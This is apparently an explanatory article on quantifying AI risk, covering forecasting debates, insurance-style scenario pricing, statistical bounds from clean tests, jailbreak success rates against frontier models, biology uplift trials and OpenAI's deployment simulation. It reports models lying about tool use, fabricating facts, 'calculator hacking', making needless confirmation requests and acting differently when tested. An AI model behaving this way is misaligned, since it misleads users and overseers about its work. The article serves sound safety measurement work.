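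Such a bias could be detected with far fewer than a trillion questions if both forecasters answered the same ones, which the trillion figure assumes they don't. Their scores would be identical on the 99 in 100 questions where they agree, so luck on those would cancel out. About 80,000 questions would then be enough, of which some 800 would concern events with a true probability below 1%. A forecasting organisation could collect 800 questions about unlikely events, but not 800 about events that resemble an AI catastrophe. Someone who is well calibrated on rare floods and bank failures may still be wrong about AI.

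By contrast, the logarithmic score, another common measure, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages unsure forecasters to choose the higher end of their range.

### Whether such probabilities can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using forecasts of AI catastrophes, though not to researchers making them or companies using them. They argue that a government that restricts the release of AI models, for example, disadvantages people who would have benefited, and owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept.

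Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see only three ways to justify a probability: comparable past cases, an established theory, or the forecaster's judgement. A car insurer can use past accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. Extinction caused by AI has no comparable cases or established theory, so forecasters have only their judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts gave estimates between 0.25% and 12% for AI causing human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The participants had months to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

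Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the figures are too high. They argue that people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Both effects are plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. They have therefore shown only that the figures could be too high.

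The warning against multiplying these probabilities by the size of the harm is hard to rebut. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which would justify almost any precaution. A 0.01% chance amounts to 800,000. If the evidence can't distinguish 1% from 0.01%, a cost-benefit analysis that depends on the difference rests on a guess.

A reader replied in a comment below the essay that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. That is also a claim about likelihood, and it has no better data behind it. They recommend policies that would help across a range of possible risks, even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked that these policies also help if the risk is high, which seems fair.

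Defenders of forecasting also argue that stating numbers reveals disagreements that people miss when they use only words. Two officials can agree that a risk is "serious" when one means 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They take this as evidence that people misread probabilities. It also supports the use of numbers, since without hers nobody would have noticed how unusual her optimism was. Once people have stated their numbers, they can look for the reasons they disagree. In the project with the 20% and 0.12% groups, participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

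Another argument is that every decision implies a probability anyway. If the chatbot's maker refuses to estimate the chance of an attack and fixes the dosing errors first, it is acting as if that chance were below 0.48% (1 in 208) a year, provided it cares equally about all injuries. Calculating this threshold doesn't justify it, so the public still doesn't get the explanation that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. But experts then only need to judge whether the chance is above the threshold, which they can often do even when their estimates are far apart.

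Another reader of the essay pointed out that a forecast of catastrophe already accounts for what the forecaster expects people to do to prevent it, which is a problem for both sides. If forecasters give a low figure because they expect strict regulation, that figure is no argument against regulating. Conditional forecasts partly solve this. The Delphi experts gave separate estimates with and without new safeguards, and the specialists on biological risk did the same for particular measures. The drop from 1.5% to 0.4% can be more useful to a policymaker than either figure alone, because someone who thinks both are too high may still accept that the safeguards remove most of the added risk.

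### Pricing losses that have never happened

Insurers routinely set prices for rare disasters, and some researchers want to apply their methods to AI. In the simplest insurance model, the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each event, so an insurer has to estimate how often events happen and how much each one costs. For frontier AI, there are few past claims to base these estimates on, and nobody has a full list of the possible events. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of yet. They warn against what they call the Lucretius problem, the tendency to believe that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

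Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues propose that one team write a detailed account of a catastrophe, including who does what and in which order. Separate underwriters then estimate its probability and cost, also considering real events. An agency combines and publishes the estimates, and the process starts again with a new scenario. The two groups would stay independent so that writers don't set the odds of their own scenarios. In the researchers' mathematical model, the process gives better estimates than relying on history alone. The model assumes that nobody forgets a scenario once someone has imagined it, and the researchers have not yet tested the process on AI.

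*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes an exercise for AI similar to one that the US Treasury runs for terrorism. Once a year, the Treasury sends insurers an invented attack and asks what it would cost them. One scenario was a car bomb in Atlanta with 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, and the Treasury specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. In another, an attack on nuclear power plants, the estimated losses came to more than $240 billion. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of those required to respond do so. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year.

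The exercise mainly produces estimates of severity, because the Treasury asks what an attack would cost if it happened, not how likely it is. An insurer can give less weight to the least plausible catastrophes only if somebody asks for a probability, as *Dark Speculation* proposes. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit claim that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears in this way. The chance of a bomb on that exact corner at 11 o'clock on a given Tuesday is practically zero, so the underwriters would have to decide how wide a class of attacks the story represents, and their decision could change the probability a thousandfold.

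If an attack through the chatbot's security gap injured 1,000 people and each injury cost $50,000, the loss would be $50 million. An insurer pricing this risk would expect to pay out an average of $50,000 a year if it believed the first security expert, and $5 million if it believed the third. The arithmetic mean of the three estimates gives about $1.85 million, and the geometric mean gives $500,000. The insurer has a stronger reason than a survey participant to think carefully, because a wrong figure costs it money, but it has no more evidence about the attack.

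Opinions differ on whether insurers will take on such risks. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could provide billions of dollars of cover for AI by 2030 if the industry cooperates on collecting incident data, modelling catastrophes and setting standards. It argues that catastrophes such as loss of control over AI need separate, purpose-built arrangements. EconoFact, which publishes briefings on economic policy, notes that insurers often doubt they can cover large AI losses because they lack reliable data on incidents. Some AI companies have considered setting aside their investors' money instead of relying on insurance. An insurer's refusal to cover the chatbot against an attack doesn't show that an attack is likely, because the insurer may be unable to tell whether the probability is 0.1% or 10%.

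## What test results show before release

Once the designers have a working chatbot, they can measure how often it gives a dangerous answer to a question about a dose, which they previously had to guess. Suppose they ask it 3,000 such questions and a pharmacist finds that all the answers are safe. The observed failure rate is zero, but with 100,000 dosing conversations a month, the public will ask more questions like these on an average day than the whole test included.

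### The upper bound after a clean test

Suppose each answer has a probability *p* of being dangerous, independently of the others. The chance that *n* answers are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high *p* makes a clean test unlikely, so a clean test is evidence against high values of *p*. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

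*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives this formula for small medical trials. When *p* is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is almost exactly e^(−np). Since e^(−3) is just under 0.05, *np* is about 3, so the bound is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this shortcut to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications. They limit it to samples of more than 30 patients.

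After 3,000 clean tests, a chatbot's rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, which is the upper bound at 95% confidence. The 95% means that if the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, a set of 3,000 tests would come out clean at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this chatbot's rate is below 1 in 1,000, because that chance also depends on what the designers knew before testing. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n, where n is the number of tests.

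| Clean tests | Upper bound on the rate (95% confidence) | Chance of a clean test if the true rate is 1 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 94% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 55% |
| 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 5% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |

The designers' best guess was 1 in 5,000. A chatbot with that rate would pass all 3,000 tests 55% of the time, so passing does little to confirm or refute the guess. Showing that the rate is no higher than 1 in 5,000 takes about 15,000 tests without a failure, and a chatbot whose true rate is exactly 1 in 5,000 has only a 5% chance of passing them all. A chatbot would need a true rate of about 1 in 67,000 to have an 80% chance, so a developer who wants to prove a limit this way needs a product much safer than the limit.

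A single dangerous answer among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 1 in 630. The designers might then repair the fault, ask the same question again and report a clean test. But the other 2,999 answers came from the old version, and the repair may have corrected that one answer without correcting the answers to similar questions. To claim the original bound, they would need to ask the repaired version 3,000 new questions and get no dangerous answers.

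Measuring a rate takes far more tests than putting an upper limit on it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that it takes 10 million tests to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. By the same formula, measuring the chatbot's rate of 1 in 5,000 with the same relative precision would take 500,000 tests.

Public safety benchmarks are much smaller. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that gives harmful answers to 1 in 1,000 prompts would have a 73% chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT (313 prompts) and a 59% chance on AdvBench (520 prompts). The largest set covered in the paper had 2,100 prompts, and a perfect score there still allows a harmful-answer rate of 1 in 701.

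### From a bound to a number of injuries

A rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 100 dangerous answers a month. If the later steps of the chain stayed the same, the estimate would rise from 0.4 to 2 injuries a month.

A cautious assessor might report the upper bound, 2, as the estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that such caution can backfire when someone uses the figure in a later decision, and concludes that "it is better to be candid than conservative". For example, the maker may have to choose between fixing the dosing errors and closing the security gap. The security gap accounts for 10 expected injuries a year if the chance of an attack is 1%. The dosing errors account for 4.8 at the best estimate but 24 at the upper bound, so a maker who used the upper bound would fix the smaller problem first.

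The alternative is to combine the test with earlier evidence. If the designers thought before testing that the rate was equally likely to be 1 in 1,000, 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 25,000, the chatbot would have a 5%, 55% or 89% chance, respectively, of passing all 3,000 tests. After it passes them all, the probabilities of the three rates become 3%, 37% and 60%, in proportion to those chances. The average rate falls from about 1 in 2,400 to about 1 in 7,600. The reliability of this estimate depends on the starting guesses, but anyone who disagrees with them can redo the calculation with their own.

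Multiplying several bounds also makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5%, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. For example, multiplying the upper limits of the chatbot's three uncertain steps gives 27 times the central estimate, but if the errors are independent, the combined upper limit should be 6.7 times that estimate.

### Independence, realism and grading

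The 3/n bound assumes that the tests are independent, that the questions resemble real use, and that the grader recognises a dangerous answer.

Testers often break the assumption of independence by writing questions in batches. Suppose the designers write 100 questions about each of 30 medicines. If the chatbot has learned the wrong figure for a medicine, it may get all 100 wrong. In the extreme case, where the answers about any one medicine are all safe or all dangerous, the 3,000 answers amount to only 30 independent tests, and the designers' bound is about 1 in 10.

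Failures tend to cluster. Kim and colleagues gave three small language models thousands of versions of the same school arithmetic problems, changing only the names and numbers. On a problem about coloured balls, 82% of one model's errors came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. On a recipe problem, 86% of another model's errors came when the recipe called for 1 cup of water. The bound still holds if testers draw each question at random from real use, because the cases that cause failures then appear about as often as they will after release. But a set of questions written by hand can miss most of a model's failures on a problem by leaving out one number.

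Kim and colleagues also used the clustering to estimate failure rates with fewer tests. Their program learned which numbers caused failures, tested those more often, and gave each failure there less weight in the final rate. In the best case, random sampling would have needed 156 times as many tests for the same precision. However, the program must find some failures before it can learn from them, and the team left out problems on which a model failed too rarely to measure.

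Published results don't always make the number of independent tests clear. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined a selection of developers' reports and found that one OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. In a Google report, a challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts. The 3/n formula can't be applied directly to such counts. A reported "0%" without the number of tests can't be used at all, since it could be a rounded 0.4%.

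Asking each question once is fine for estimating an average rate, but it is a poor way to decide whether a particular question is safe. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer on one attempt and a dangerous one on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that, for one small model, the verdict from a single answer differed from the majority verdict of 20 answers on about 7.5% of prompts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to the same model. It complied with 1.6% of them when asked once for its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

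Realism is harder to check than independence. A pharmacist writing test questions will probably give the patient's age, weight and other medicines, while a worried parent may leave out all three. Even when the meaning stays the same, wording can change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, as Angell and colleagues found when they had a language model reword harmful requests without adding any tricks. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

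An unreliable grader can distort the result in either direction. If the pharmacist notices only 80% of dangerous answers, the bound after 3,000 apparently clean tests rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 800. This small correction assumes that the grader misses answers at random. If the designers use a second language model as the grader, and it has learned the same wrong dose as the chatbot from the same websites, it will miss that error every time, however many tests they run. False alarms can also outnumber real failures. A grader that wrongly flags 1 safe answer in 1,000 would raise about three false alarms in 3,000 tests, whereas a chatbot with a true rate of 1 in 5,000 would give 0.6 dangerous answers on average, so somebody has to check the flagged answers by hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly tells medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects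 before they accept that it found none.

### Failure rates that apply only under attack

A test rate is usually conditional, meaning that it applies only when something else has already happened. The chatbot's rate of dangerous answers is 1 in 5,000 in conversations about doses, but 1 in 100,000 over all its conversations.

Results from tests of safeguards against deliberate misuse apply only when somebody is attacking the model, which is a much narrower condition. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes such results for new models. The company tries to get past each model's safeguards with jailbreaks, messages designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The table gives its results for attackers seeking help with chemical or biological weapons from three models released in November 2026. The last column is calculated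 from the biological rate, assuming 50 independent attempts.

| Model | Chemical, per attempt | Biological, per attempt | At least one success in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 96% |

A headline that GPT-6.2 Astra "fails 2.9% of the time" would be badly wrong about ordinary use, since almost nobody who talks to the model is attacking it. It could also overstate how well the model resists a determined attacker, who won't stop after one try.

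The assumption that attempts are independent is also doubtful. In Gray Swan's public contests, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models and got past the safeguards 157,308 times, or 2.8% of the time. Only 1,179 people succeeded at least once. If everyone had made the average number of attempts, more than 1,200, and each attempt had had an independent 2.8% chance of success, practically all of them would have succeeded. Many contestants probably gave up early, and some were probably much more skilled than others. The likelihood of misuse therefore depends on who attacks a model as well as how often they try.

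Getting from a success rate to a likelihood of harm takes several more probabilities. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people a year seriously try to get this kind of help from a model. Each makes 50 attempts, and 77% succeed at least once. For 1 in 100 of those who succeed, the answer is correct and supplies something they needed and could not have found elsewhere. Of those people, 1 in 1,000 goes on to cause harm. The expected number of harmful events is

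1,000 × 0.77 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0077 a year, or about one in 130 years.

Gray Swan's tests provide evidence for only one of these four numbers, the success rate. The other three could each be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so a more precise success rate would hardly improve the estimate. A better safeguard that halved the success rate per attempt, from 2.9% to 1.45%, would reduce the share of attackers who succeed within 50 attempts by only about a third, from 77% to 52%.

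### Trials with and without a model

The example's figure of 1 in 100, for people who get something they could not have found elsewhere, is a claim about marginal risk. Researchers can test such claims with a randomised trial. They randomly assign volunteers to work with or without an AI model, give both groups the same task and compare the results. Because the assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike on average.

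Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest published trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers worked alone on five laboratory tasks in up to 39 four-hour sessions. One group of 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, run without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

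The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few successes, the 95% interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The result doesn't rule out a real effect, just as finding no failures in 3,000 tests doesn't rule out a low failure rate.

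The trial was too small because the tasks turned out harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the lower rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results from the same trial suggest that the models helped a little. People with models did better on four of the five tasks. They also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The team combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is the most useful figure for a risk model, but it is weaker evidence than the main result because the team chose the analysis after seeing the low success rates.

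A later analysis suggests that newer models may help more. For the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the volunteers' chat transcripts and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. On one task, the original study had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, of whom 12 succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been 41% rather than 21%, although people who got the first part right may also have been more capable in general. Choosing materials needed no manual skill, but the models had often given wrong advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the figure of 1.4 is probably out of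 date.

Trials on a computer have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Averaging the 4.16 and the 1.4 would be a mistake, because the first measures correct answers and the second measures physical results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against comparing such estimates directly and recommends reporting them separately for different kinds of user. A well-equipped state team may gain less in relative terms than a beginner, but a small improvement in that team's abilities could matter more.

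The chatbot's maker could run a similar trial to find its marginal risk. Volunteers would read about an imaginary patient and choose a dose, half with the chatbot and half with whatever they normally use. If 3% of the chatbot group and 4% of the other group chose a wrong dose, the chatbot would be preventing errors overall. The trial would need about 5,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It would also measure wrong choices rather than injuries, which are far less common, and volunteers might be less careful with an imaginary patient than with a real one.

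### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

The 3/n bound uses only whether the model failed each test question. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from the same questions by measuring how close the model came to failing each one.

The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that a randomly generated answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A tester can estimate it by asking the same query thousands of times and counting how often the behaviour appears. When the unwanted answer is a specific piece of text, the tester can also calculate the probability directly, because a language model assigns a probability to each word it might produce next. A single test usually can't distinguish a query that produces the behaviour 1 time in 50 from one that produces it 1 time in a billion.

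Most of the danger often comes from a few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of queries will tend to include worse ones. Jones and colleagues therefore look at extreme quantiles. Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only 1 query in *n* reaches or exceeds. A test with 1,000 queries can estimate Q(1,000) but gives no direct evidence about Q(100,000), which is the relevant quantile if the public will send 100,000 queries.

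To extrapolate from the test to release, Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as *p* does. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, predicts that for many distributions the highest scores will lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries, *n*. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

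Suppose the chatbot's maker is instead worried that the chatbot tells people to stop taking a prescribed medicine without asking their doctor. The maker measures the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 relevant questions. The tenth highest, which estimates Q(100), is 0.0001, and the highest, which estimates Q(1,000), is 0.01. The negative base-10 logarithms of these probabilities are 4 and 2, so this value halved as the number of queries rose tenfold. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase, the forecast is as follows.

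| Queries | Top elicitation probability | Minus its logarithm | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 4 | −0.60 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 2 | −0.30 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.30 | Forecast |

The score rises by 0.30 in each row, forming the straight line. (Natural logarithms would change the scores but not the forecast.) Among 100,000 questions, the maker should expect one for which about a third of the answers are dangerous, a far higher rate than for any question in the test.

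The same curve also gives the expected total number of failures, which is five or six if the public asks 100,000 such questions once each. At least one failure after release is therefore almost certain. Yet if the maker had run an ordinary test, asking each of the 1,000 test questions once, the chance of seeing any failure would have been about 2%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models from 2024. They generated large sets of queries seeking harmful information and used 100 to 1,000 of them to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they encourage a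 developer to release a model that needs more work.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of them were off by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average absolute error was below 0.02, so most of these large misses probably involved tiny probabilities. Predicting one in a trillion when the true probability is one in a billion is a huge relative error, but it would seldom change a decision about release.

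A forecast that rests on ten points depends heavily on the highest of them. In the chatbot example, a line through only the two measured values gives a forecast of 0.32 at 100,000 queries. That forecast would have been 0.10 if the worst test question's probability had been 0.003 instead of 0.01, and 0.60 if it had been 0.03. Fitting all ten points reduces this sensitivity, but a different random set of 1,000 questions could still give a noticeably different forecast. The maker could repeat the fit on several random subsets of the questions and report the spread.

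The method also assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source. This was true in the experiments because Jones and colleagues split one large collection of queries in two. Real users may change their questions as they learn what works, and a new feature may attract people with different problems. The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, so using the line for a service with billions of queries would extend it far beyond the tested range.

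### Work since then

Most of the experiments used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer by repeated sampling took too many samples. Angell and colleagues have since reduced the number needed. They alter a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, collect answers from the altered version, and correct for the alteration. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 1 time in 10 and the original gives it 1 time in 10,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. This gave about the same estimates as repeatedly sampling the original model, with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The technique needs access to the model's internals, so an outside tester usually couldn't use it on a commercial product. It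 also still relies on a second model to judge which answers are harmful.

A developer also has to decide whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate the probability of harm. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared ways of estimating probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion on very small language models. Their own method was generally more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but an older method that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates counted for much more. The chatbot's maker might reasonably prefer the older method when deciding whether to release a product that could injure people, and Parulekar and Liu's when choosing which of two faults to fix.

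*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers without access to a model's internals can find rare failures in stages. A program finds the prompts that produce the worst tenth of answers, looks among similar prompts for the worst tenth of those, and so on. Three such stages reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The program needed as few as 200 answers to estimate how often a model would produce extremely long or repetitive text. But it builds its prompts from a mathematical formula, and the estimated probabilities changed a great deal when the formula changed. Eshra and colleagues therefore recommend using the figures to compare models under the same conditions, not to estimate how often the behaviour will occur in real use.

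## Predicting failure rates by replaying past conversations

Deployment simulation means replaying past conversations with a new model to predict, before release, how often the model will misbehave. OpenAI published the method in June 2026. A pharmacist who writes test questions for the chatbot has to guess what the public will ask, but once an earlier version is in use, its makers can take the questions from real conversations.

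Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from four successive deployments: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The last three each had a predecessor in the set, so the researchers could forecast them. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour for each release, making 60 forecasts in total.

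### The steps of a replay

The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model and deletes everything that came after each one. The new model then writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product. Suppose a mother told the old model about her son's cough, gave his age, and asked how much syrup he could have. The new model receives all of this, including the old model's earlier answers, and replies to her last question.

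An automated audit then searches the new replies for untracked kinds of misbehaviour. The developer adds any it finds to the list and settles on a grader for each behaviour on the list. In this study, the grader was another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, with written instructions for recognising the behaviour. The share of replies the grader flags is the forecast. If it flags 12 in 100,000 regenerated replies, the developer expects the same rate after release.

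After release, the developer runs the same graders on the new model's real replies and compares the failure rate with the forecast. The graders have to stay the same because a stricter grader would make the model look worse than the forecast. However, if the graders miss the same errors both times, the forecast and the measured rate can agree even though both are too low.

Eleven of the 20 behaviours were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. One of these was new with GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking".

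### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) measures errors as ratios, so a forecast of 5 or 20 for a true rate of 10 is off by a factor of 2. The median error was a factor of 1.5, which is close for behaviours that mostly occur in fewer than 1 in 300 replies. The largest errors were roughly ten times the median.

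A developer deciding whether to release a model may care more about whether a problem will get better or worse than about its exact rate. The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

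The second figure slightly understates how well the difficult prompts predicted the direction of change. In three of their six misses, they gave no direction because none of the models had failed any of the prompts about extremism. In the 10 cases where they did give a direction, they were right in 7 and the simulation was right in 9. With the smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

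The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
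| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very useful because it correctly predicted a threefold rise. The forecast for calculator hacking was the worst of the 20, too low by a factor of 21. A developer who trusted it would have thought the problem was nearly solved when it was about to triple. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

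### Compared with assuming that nothing changes

The simplest forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. It takes no extra computation, and the simulation did not clearly beat it. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecast scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, which means that if neither method were better, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur 66% of the time.

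Median errors lead to the same conclusion. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a median error of a factor of about 1.5 for both the simulation and the assumption of no change. The largest error was a factor of 21 for the simulation and about 5 for the assumption of no change.

Williams and colleagues explain that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the old rate was hard to improve on as a prediction. The simulation was also biased, which mattered most when the real change was small. Its prediction was closer than the old rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9.

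A developer can't use this distinction before release, because it knows only which rates the simulation predicts will change, not which ones will. Eight of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's measured rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and five of those eight were in the right direction. The other three, for harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, were well below the old rates, but the actual rates rose.

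Twenty behaviours in one release is also a small sample. The simulation would have had the better average score if the set had not included fabricating facts.

### A forecast revised after release

The researchers registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. By then the public had been using the model for about six weeks, so team members could have formed an impression of it in other ways, even though they had not seen the outcomes.

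After seeing the outcomes, they also corrected two mistakes. One was a copying error that had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. The other had weakened the forecasts based on difficult prompts. Williams and colleagues report the results for all three stages:

| Forecasts | Better than no change | Better than difficult prompts |
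|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| April, after changes to the simulation | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, with corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The only forecasts made before release had no clear advantage over either alternative. The final comparison with difficult prompts has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the researchers say it doesn't count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. To their credit, they published all three rows, though the middle one alone would have made the method look much better.

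### Where the errors came from

A replay's prediction can be wrong because the simulated conditions differ from the real product or because people ask the new model different things. To separate these two sources of error, Williams and colleagues ran a second replay after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own real conversations. The model and messages were the same as in those conversations, so any difference between the replayed and real replies had to come from the simulated conditions. The two replays differed only in their messages, so comparing them showed the effect of people asking different things.

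Suppose the chatbot's makers use old conversations to forecast 10 dangerous answers per 100,000. A second replay, using the new version's own conversations, gives 15, and the real rate is 30. The forecast was three times too low, with the change in questions accounting for a factor of 1.5 and the unrealistic conditions for a factor of 2. If the real rate had been 10, the two errors would have cancelled and the forecast would have matched the real rate, so one good forecast is weak evidence that a simulation is realistic.

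For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real conditions. If the simulation had matched real conditions perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software than ChatGPT uses, a problem they say they have since fixed. This is encouraging because developers control their own software, unlike what people ask.

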